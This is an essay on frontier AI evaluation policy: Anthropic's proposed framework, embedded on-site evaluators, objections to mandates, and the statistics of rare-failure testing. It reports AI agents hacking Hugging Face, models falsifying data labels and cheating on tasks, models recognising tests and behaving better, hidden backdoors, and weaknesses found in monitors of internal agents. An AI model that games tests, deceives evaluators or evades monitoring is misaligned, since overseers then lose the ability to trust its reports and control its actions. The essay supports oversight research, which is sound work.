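In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lighter system in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to address four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up any of these.

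Anthropic proposes that each developer publish a risk report at least every six months, covering every model it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. The report would set out what the models can do, how that could lead to a catastrophe, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. A reader of the public version should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything. Anthropic adds that six months may prove too long if AI progress speeds up.

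An independent evaluator would then get the unredacted report, access to the developer's most capable models, and the right to ask questions and receive reasonable answers. The evaluator would publish a review saying whether the report's information and reasoning are adequate, whether the redactions are appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagrees with any key claim, especially about the overall level of risk. As long as they protected confidential information, evaluators could generally publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer treated them.

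Between reports, the developer would have to publish a system card when it gives general access to a model that is materially more capable than any it has deployed. It would also have to publish one when it deploys a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater capability. It would report serious safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days.

The evaluator's review follows the reporting calendar, so the duty doesn't guarantee an outside test before each launch. A developer could release a much stronger model the day after publishing its risk report. The public would immediately get a system card written by the developer, but the evaluator's next scheduled review could be more than six months away. Anthropic's framework includes options that would let the government block dangerous models, but these also depend on someone examining the model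 in time.

Reviews also take time. METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on May 8. If developers report every six months and the outside review arrives about three months after each report, the public has the review for only about half the time before the next report. A law could set a deadline for the review as well as for the report.

### What should trigger a new review

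Anthropic's conditions for a new system card depend on the word "materially", which has no settled definition. Accountants have thresholds for when an error in a company's books is large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues note that AI auditors have no agreed equivalent, and that changes in a model's behaviour can be subtle or gradual.

Suppose a new version scores five percentage points higher on a biology test. The gain may be trivial, or it may be enough to get an amateur past the one step that used to stop them from making a pathogen. Changes to safeguards can be just as hard to judge. If a developer replaces a filter with one that blocks more hacking requests but fewer biological ones, it could reasonably describe its safeguards as stronger or weaker.

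Small capability gains can also add up unnoticed, for example over a series of open-weight releases. If a review starts only when a model is 10% more capable than its predecessor, a developer whose releases each improve by 4% will never face one. Comparing each model with the last one reviewed would fix this.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) suggests review triggers that depend less on test scores. These include a serious incident, evidence that a safety control has failed, an increase in the tools or computing power a model can use for reasoning and other tasks, and a change in how the company monitors its agents or what it lets them do. Most of these are easier to recognise than a "material" gain in capability. But many are visible only inside the company, so the evaluator depends on the developer to report them. Some also come too late, since an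 incident triggers a review only after the harm.

Reviews at fixed dates catch changes that the developer failed to report or considered too small to count, while reviews triggered by material changes catch a large change that comes just after a scheduled review. With both in place, the definition of "material" doesn't have to be perfect, because a change it wrongly excludes will still be reviewed at the next fixed date.

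### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed that evaluators work inside the developer's offices, with access similar to that of the staff who assess risks there. They identify seven choices that developers and evaluators have to make. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, have both promised to host such embedded assessments.

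| Design choice | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| What to examine | At least the monitoring of the company's own AI agents, the limits on what those agents can reach, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intend |
| How to gather evidence | Work with live systems, staff and documents |
| How long to stay | Continuously |
| When to look harder | After a serious incident or a material change |
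| What terms to agree | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all settled in advance |
| What to publish | A detailed report at least every quarter; the developer may redact sensitive facts but not findings it dislikes |
| Where to take serious concerns | A named senior employee, then the board; eventually the government, if the company fails to act |

An on-site evaluator can read the policy, ask the engineer who runs a system whether people follow the policy, and then test the system. A remote evaluator could do some of this, but a copy of an internal system that the developer prepares for outsiders may not match the real one, and keeping it up to date takes a lot of work. An on-site evaluator can also examine a model during training. Charnock and colleagues note that a tendency to deceive may appear during training and later become hidden, so that tests of the finished model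 do not detect it.

An evaluator who stays permanently doesn't have to relearn the systems, renegotiate access and catch up on changes at each visit, and can check whether a repair still works a month later. American regulators already take this approach in other industries, stationing at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and keeping examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

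Where that isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews that last until the evaluators have answered their questions, with extra visits after important changes. They also discuss unannounced visits, which give a company no time to prepare. Such visits are a good remedy for reviews that have become routine, but they are hard to organise when each visitor needs vetting, a company laptop and an escort.

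### What the pilots involved

In the first pilot, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and the company fixed one within a day. METR's published account describes no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix them, and the two sides had only tentative plans for a follow-up.

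METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, ran a second pilot at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but worked under escort and on devices that never left the building. They too found new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

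The evaluators assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on July 21, and the company was already expanding it while they worked. The public summary appeared three months later, on October 22. This supports the complaint that assessments go out of date, but it also shows that working inside the company doesn't solve the problem if the evaluators leave after three weeks.

During the same summer, METR and Redwood also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people planned to spend two days on site and needed six. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and excluded its own planned repairs. The evaluators had around 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used AI agents for much of the reading, and the agents made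 mistakes. The evaluators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI, so a permanent team may cost more than an estimate based on salaries alone.

### Secrecy and closeness to the host

Developers worry that evaluators will take their secrets to competitors. Charnock and colleagues reply that deep access is safer on site, where the company controls the devices and nobody sends passwords over the internet. Evaluators could also agree to wait before joining a rival, as some bank examiners must before working for a bank they supervised. This seems a fair answer for documents and code, but it is less convincing for conversations an evaluator overhears. The company's own employees pose a similar risk, though, since they can often move straight to a rival.

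Secrecy does more damage to what the public learns. In the OpenAI pilot, the company received a 61-page report and everyone else got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose where it had done so. Such a review can make the company safer, but outsiders can't tell whether the company addressed the findings.

Later agreements are better on this point. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and nearly the same access as its own risk assessors. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News) reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block publication and can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the redactions.

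OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that Altman promised. A four-month project also falls short of continuous review.

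Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may come to like them or need their goodwill. METR acknowledges in its account of the Hugging Face investigation that it relies on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again. It says these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. If METR felt this pressure after six days, even though it takes no payment, an evaluator that stays for years will presumably feel it more.

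Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, or having colleagues who don't work at the company check the findings. Evaluators who rotate out take their useful knowledge of the company with them, so the outside check looks like the better first step. Neither measure addresses business ties between evaluator and developer. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing arrangements in which the evaluator has other significant business with the developer.

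A legal duty would remove some of this pressure, since a developer that had to host evaluators couldn't respond to a harsh report by denying them access. The developer might still choose a more lenient evaluator next time. Anthropic's framework suggests that government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

### Too few evaluators

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Security companies may have an interest in selling more security work, but the pilots support his point, since one person needed three weeks to examine part of one monitoring system.

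Placing even six full-time specialists at each of the five or so American frontier developers would take about 30 people, from a field with only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to attract more people eventually, but they acknowledge that until then evaluators may have to move staff away from testing models before release.

That tradeoff could be good for hosted models but bad for a model whose weights the developer is about to publish. If a law kept every evaluator busy with quarterly reports, none would be free to examine such a model before its release.

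## The case against a mandatory evaluation

Most critics of mandatory evaluation object less to testing than to giving the government a say over releases. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, opposes any approval requirement but wants Congress to give CAISI more money for voluntary testing. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chair of a White House technology council, would rely on liability. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wants outside auditors to examine the largest developers and is open to making those audits compulsory. An objection to one kind of mandate may therefore not apply to another.

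| Objection | What it counts against | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The science is too young | Mainly binding evaluations | Evidence about today's models; a forecast about how fast rules will age |
| Delay | Binding evaluations and fixed waiting periods | Evidence that delays happen; a forecast of their cost |
| Advantage to incumbents | Every mandate | Forecast |
| Political misuse | Binding evaluations that officials control | Evidence |
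| False confidence and weaker liability | Every mandate | Forecast |
| Rivals abroad | Every mandate that slows or burdens developers | Forecast |
| A model is the wrong thing to regulate | Testing tied to a single model | Evidence |

### An immature science

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) contrasts language models with drugs. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so researchers can measure its risks, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and an almost endless range of inputs. Developers still can't predict or eliminate hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact. Lyons doubts that a government programme could do better and certify a model as safe.

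In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball adds that nobody yet knows what good safety practice looks like, and that developers can learn it only by watching people use their models on a large scale. Ball thought a government standard written that month might be irrelevant by September. Laws last much longer than that, and a Lawfare essay warns that rules passed as experiments tend to stay on the books unless legislators give them an expiry date.

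This is a convincing argument against a certificate of safety, but a less convincing one against a duty to look for particular dangers and report the findings. Lyons praises Anthropic for discovering Mythos's hacking ability through its own tests before general release. If the company's staff could find it in time, outsiders with similar access presumably could too. A law could also expire after a few years and leave the design of the tests to the evaluator.

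A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticises the premise that anyone can determine a model's risk before observing how it behaves in use. If the criticism is right, it supports reviewing models after release more than it supports having no mandate.

### Delay

Castro notes that developers often build new models within months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Ball explains that even a short wait is expensive because developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins fall. A delay also keeps the model from people who would use it to defend their own systems.

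Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues, in comments that Encode AI reproduces, that barriers to release don't address the risks from a company's internal use of a model. She says they also delay scrutiny of the model by outside experts.

In the summer of 2026, the public lost access to Fable 5 for weeks, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Ball predicted in June that the government would refuse every general release until it had a safety standard, but the delay was shorter than he feared. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) reports that Fable was back by mid-July with tighter safeguards, although nobody outside knew what standard it had met.

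How long a mandatory review would delay a release depends on its design. The American AI Security Act would allow at most 60 days, so the comparison with aircraft seems strained. Suppose a developer has four months before a rival matches its model. If a 30-day review holds back only that developer, the developer loses a quarter of its lead. If the rival also has to wait 30 days, the lead starts later but stays about the same length. An advisory evaluation that runs alongside the developer's own final tests might add no delay.

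A law could also protect defensive uses by giving selected partners the model before the evaluation ends. Anthropic similarly gave Mythos to a small coalition, including Amazon and Google, so they could strengthen their defences. Under the June executive order, by contrast, the government's review comes before trusted partners get access.

Some supporters think evaluation would speed up AI adoption. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, cites a global survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI, but we can't tell from this figure whether an independent test would reassure them.

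### Large incumbents

Lyons argues that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic can afford compliance much more easily than startups, so licensing would leave fewer competitors. In a September 2026 post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks writes that OpenAI and Anthropic already have a duopoly at the frontier. He says their requests for regulation look like a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Vice President JD Vance compared such requests to a Trojan horse, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*.

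The worry about startups is weak if the rule covers only frontier models, because a company that can afford to train one can also afford an evaluation. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that a high compute threshold automatically exempts smaller developers, since the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

A more serious worry is that the leading developers will shape the tests their competitors must pass. The Hindustan Times article reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk helped to stall Hassabis's proposed standards body, partly because they feared it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zuckerberg and Musk run rival developers, and Sacks's venture firm holds stakes in AI companies. The companies asking for rules have interests too, so either side's motives are weak evidence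 about whether the worry is justified.

A Lawfare article on self-regulatory bodies says careful design can limit capture. Its proposed body would bind every frontier developer, and members could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also points to the industry-run regulator of American brokerage firms as an example of a regulator whose rules keep pace with its industry. No American developer has yet faced a mandatory evaluation, so we can only guess whether a similar body would protect challengers in AI.

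### Political misuse

Castro argues that technical decisions become political once a developer needs permission to release a model. A permission requirement would, for example, have let the government hold up all of Anthropic's frontier releases during the company's dispute with the Department of War. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, which may begin with safety and end with restrictions on speech. Sacks expects Democrats to use model approvals to suppress "disinformation" and dissent, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

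Sacks's claim is a prediction, but there is already evidence of political pressure on the evaluator. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre, which has since changed its name, also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator in that position would find it hard to give a verdict that conflicted with the White House's view of a company.

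However, all of this happened without a mandate. Londoño opposes an "FDA for AI" but argues that the present arrangement may be worse. The administration restricted Fable without a published expert assessment, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the restrictions lifted. A statute could require the government to publish its reasons and give the company a right of appeal. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still described the federal scheme as de facto licensing.

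Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Court review would help, though a developer losing revenue every week might give in before the court ruled.

Castro also compares models to speech, which US officials generally can't require approval for in advance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, so the outcome of a challenge to licensing is uncertain. A law that required testing but gave officials no power to block release would probably be easier to defend in court.

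### False confidence and weaker liability

Lyons thinks a certificate would provide "at most a false sense of security". Customers might drop their own checks, and lawsuits would be harder to win if a pass counted as a defence. An advisory evaluation could have the same effect if the developer advertised a favourable report. But Lyons offers no evidence that customers of tested models become less careful. A law could reduce the danger by requiring evaluators to publish what they did and didn't test, and by stating that a good result is no defence in court.

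Ball's alternative has a similar weakness. One incentive Ball suggests for certification is a safe harbour, which would protect certified developers from some lawsuits. *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains that Ball's original plan dealt mainly with civil liability for customers' misuse. That misuse could include a cyberattack, one of the cases where the threat of a lawsuit is supposed to keep the developer careful.

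### Rivals abroad and the administration's position

Castro argues that mandatory approval would burden American companies while foreign developers carried on, and that anyone could still download open-weight models from abroad. President Trump gave similar reasons in posts on September 14, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. He said that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that further restrictions would help China and damage economic growth. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

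Trump sounded more flexible in November, telling CBS "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Accounts of a speech in Shenzhen on November 19 differ on what he opposed. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". The first version would rule out a strong domestic law, but the second might rule out only international rules. The administration was also divided, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles often pushed for more scrutiny.

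Trump also said in September that the United States led every other country "by a lot". If so, a review of a month or two probably wouldn't end that lead. The James Madison Institute notes that the Chinese government can already veto AI products and control their output, although Trump says China has no guardrails. That veto may do little about hacking or biological weapons, but it means Chinese developers need official permission too.

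The objection is strongest when a foreign developer is about to publish weights that match the American model, because blocking the American model would then delay access to those capabilities only briefly. One can only forecast how often this will happen. Boak (2026) reports in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* that OpenAI's Sam Altman backed calls for slower AI development the weekend before Trump's September posts, arguing that American competitive pressure could never justify recklessness.

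Trump's appeal to existing powers also conflicts with the fear of political misuse. Officials used those powers against Fable, and Londoño complains that nobody knew the criteria.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes that frontier AI law should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. For example, it could cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

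Compute thresholds miss important models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in a proposed California law. Models like this improve when they use more computing power to answer each question, which a threshold for training compute doesn't count. It is also hard to say what counts as a new model when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones.

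Other risks come from the company, where a spy may steal the method for training a powerful model or an employee may sabotage a safety system. Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one is a capable agent and the other is weaker but knows how to make a biological weapon.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks. What a manufacturer does after releasing a drug doesn't usually make the drug riskier, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They suggest that developers could disclose new capabilities and dangerous tendencies at regular intervals, and also disclose any major decision likely to add serious risk. The law would then not need to define what counts as a new model.

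A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this, and that so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They have no good answer for a future in which many small developers can build dangerous models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't oppose mandatory evaluation in their paper. They list possible duties ranging from disclosure to independent audits of risky decisions to continuous inspection like that of nuclear plants. They endorse none of these in particular and say they may disagree about the details.

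Ball's June 2026 essay makes a more specific proposal, in which private auditors licensed by the government would check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks and how they govern the use of AI to build better AI. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, presented this as a personal view. Ball concedes that the auditors would at first hold each company only to its own rules, but hopes that common standards would emerge within a few years.

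The case for regulating companies is therefore an argument against relying on one test of one model and for repeated review. A company's duties could still include a test before release, and open-weight models would still need one.

### What the critics would rely on

Ball and Kevin Frazier have proposed a voluntary scheme in which CAISI would "kick the tires" of new models, according to Lawfare. Castro also prefers voluntary testing, because it keeps developers and the government on good terms. Voluntary testing can't cover a developer that refuses to take part.

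AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Published safety frameworks let outsiders see what a company promised, but don't stop it from changing the promise. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, finds that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its safety commitments within two years.

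Incident reporting has gaps too. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software package service, perhaps partly because the scope of the legal duty to report is unclear.

Sacks considers existing product-liability and fraud laws largely sufficient. Lyons expects lawsuits to reveal which capabilities and design choices cause harm, so that industry standards can develop from experience. Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe is about to try a stricter version, with new product-liability rules that start on December 9, 2026. Learning from lawsuits suits small, common harms better than catastrophes.

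Insurance could act earlier, because an insurer decides whether to cover a developer before anything goes wrong. Ball expects developers without a certificate to struggle to get cover. An insurer would need to know how dangerous the models are before setting a price, and would probably want somebody other than the developer to assess them.

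## What a single evaluation can detect and what a second one adds

An evaluator can test a dangerous model competently and still find nothing wrong. The developer may change the model after the evaluation. Even if the released model is the one tested, the dangerous behaviour may be too rare to turn up in the tests, the tests may fail to bring out what the model can do, the evaluator may run out of time, or the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. How much a second evaluator would help depends on which of these happened.

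### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model does something harmful with probability p each time somebody uses it. A single test misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an Apollo Research test in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. A hundred runs were enough to detect this in OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of them. As models get better behaved, evaluators need more tests to find the misbehaviour that remains.

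An evaluator who sees no failures can use the same formula to estimate how high the failure rate might still be, usually with a 95% upper bound. This is the rate at which n tests would all come back clean only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.0003, which would mean 30,000 harmful events over 100 million uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day, so 100 million uses is not an extreme figure.

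OpenAI ran a much larger test on Astra before release, replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and using an automated monitor to grade the severity of the model's conduct. The monitor never gave the top grade, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be about 0.0055%, or 5,500 cases in 100 million tasks, even if the monitor would have caught every case.

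The true rate may be zero. Whether the bound is low enough depends on the harm. Thirty thousand rude answers hardly matter, but 30,000 usable sets of instructions for making a pathogen would be a catastrophe. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that long runs of its hacking tests cost about $10 each on average, so three million would cost about $30 million.

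### When real use differs from the tests

The 3/n rule holds only if the tests are a random sample of what users will do, but attackers look for prompts that fail. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. An evaluator who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of finding one. An attacker who finds one can use it every day and post it online, and the failure rate then depends on how many people copy it.

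The tests may also be less independent than they look. An evaluator who writes 100 scenarios and words each of them 100 ways has 10,000 tests. But if the model's behavior depends only on the scenario, these amount to only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound is 3%.

Developers can bring tests closer to real use by replaying old conversations, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks. To check the replays' realism, it asked another model to pick the original from pairs of originals and replays. That model picked the replay 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from random guessing. But the tasks came from OpenAI's own employees, and OpenAI says the results are more useful for judging risk inside the company than how the model will behave with customers.

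### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by estimating the probability that the model will answer a question harmfully, which they call the question's elicitation probability. An ordinary evaluation only records whether one answer passes or fails, so it doesn't distinguish a question the model answers harmfully once in 100 attempts from one it answers harmfully once in a billion.

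The evaluator estimates these probabilities for, say, 1,000 questions, keeps the ten highest, and converts each to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory predicts that, for many distributions, the highest scores will lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. The evaluator fits a line to the ten points and extends it to a share of one in 100,000, which gives the forecast score for the worst question in a set of 100,000.

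The same line gives the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment, which can be high even if no single question is likely to produce one. If 100,000 questions each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

The forecasts were moderately accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. This advantage is important because a low forecast can lead to the release of a dangerous model.

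A factor of ten still matters, because a forecast of one in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of one in 1,000, and that difference could easily change a release decision. The experiments also extrapolated at most a thousandfold beyond the sample, while a popular model would require much more. And the method assumes that test questions and real questions come from the same source, an assumption that attackers who adapt to the model will violate. It helps with rare failures that the tests could have shown, but not with failures that the test questions could not elicit.

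### Weak elicitation

An evaluation can underestimate what a model can do if it sets too low a limit on tokens, the fragments of words that the model reads and writes while it works. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures hacking ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated time horizon from about two hours to 14.

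An evaluation with a low token limit misses the most worrying abilities first, because long tasks need the most tokens. AISI estimates that its simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert 20 hours. No model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview and other models that AISI tested on the same network were still making progress at 100 million.

Evaluators set low token limits because, until about November 2025, models usually got stuck early, so a larger budget added cost and rarely changed the result. AISI also kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one series of tests so that it could compare models over time, though it acknowledges that this understates what frontier models can do. Such a limit is sensible for tracking progress but risky for deciding on a release, because by AISI's account a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million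 tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million.

Evaluators can check whether a model's score is still rising when the token budget runs out. If it is, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. More tokens don't always raise scores. On a benchmark of medical questions, the score of every model that AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows how much an evaluation's result can depend on which version of a model is tested. In one task, the model had to design genetic sequences that evade DNA sellers' screening tools. The version intended for launch refused, while the helpful-only version set a new record, though its method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use.

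Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. When METR (2026) estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those attempts were left out, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It relied instead on other scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

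### Too little time and too little access

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but rarely have time to design new tests, build special tools for the model or rerun tests that broke. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. It got clear results from its knowledge tests but called the results "less conclusive" on tasks where the model had to carry out work. Those tasks are probably better evidence about misuse than the knowledge tests are.

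Some findings come too late to affect the first release. OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access to GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, and SecureBio tested the biology safeguards only after that. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI could still act on the result before a wider launch.

Giving evaluators more time has a drawback besides delay. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change considerably during a 20-day evaluation, so the evaluator could report on a version that nobody will use. One remedy is to start early and repeat the most important tests on the final version.

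Limited access makes some dangers almost impossible to find. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. If the trigger is a string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and an evaluator who tries 10,000 at random has about a one in 21 million chance of finding it. Examining the model's internals may reveal the backdoor without guessing the string. Charnock and colleagues add that one kind of access doesn't replace another, so a complete description of the training data won't make up for having only black-box access to the model.

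Deeper access also makes ordinary testing faster. With grey-box access, an evaluator can compute the elicitation probability of a specific harmful answer in one pass through the model. Without it, the evaluator has to estimate that probability by sampling many answers. Jones and colleagues drew between 100 and 500 per question. An evaluator with four days and black-box access is therefore short of time partly because the access is limited.

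### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, much as some diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic and two outside organisations found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised their tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by the four models it tested, but the models could tell tests from real use when asked to.

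The reported rates have since risen. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model wrote that it might be in a test. At the next setting down, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model so often showed awareness of testing and Apollo had so little time.

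How much this matters depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose it recognises half of them at random and always behaves well in those. Then only 5,000 of 10,000 clean tests carry any information, and the upper bound rises from 0.0003 to 0.0006. The evaluator can fix that by running twice as many tests. But if the model recognises every test, no number of clean results can show how it behaves elsewhere. The realistic case is probably closer to this than the 50% figure suggests, because scenarios that offer a model a tempting chance to do serious harm also look most like tests. The rates also include only the awareness that a model writes down.

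There is some evidence on the other side. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it expressed awareness of a test more often. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model expressed such awareness, the reduction was 57%, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement. Models also misjudge tests. Forkast reports that in one Apollo evaluation, the model was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples where it tried to work out what the evaluators were measuring.

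Evaluation awareness can even make a model look worse, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things it would avoid if it thought real people could be hurt. AISI calls this awareness an important limitation of its work, and it doesn't know for every test whether the effect makes a model look better or worse.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could catch misconduct and was willing to report it. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, since they may be better aligned or may have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't determine which explanation is right, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A second evaluator running the same kind of test couldn't determine this either.

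### What a second evaluator adds

Suppose two evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a particular danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But evaluators often miss things for the same reason. If each misses a danger with probability q and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both miss it is q² + rq(1 − q). Here r is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the evaluators always miss the same dangers.

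| Correlation between errors | Both evaluators miss the danger | Second evaluator catches what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.25% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 24.75% | 17.5% |
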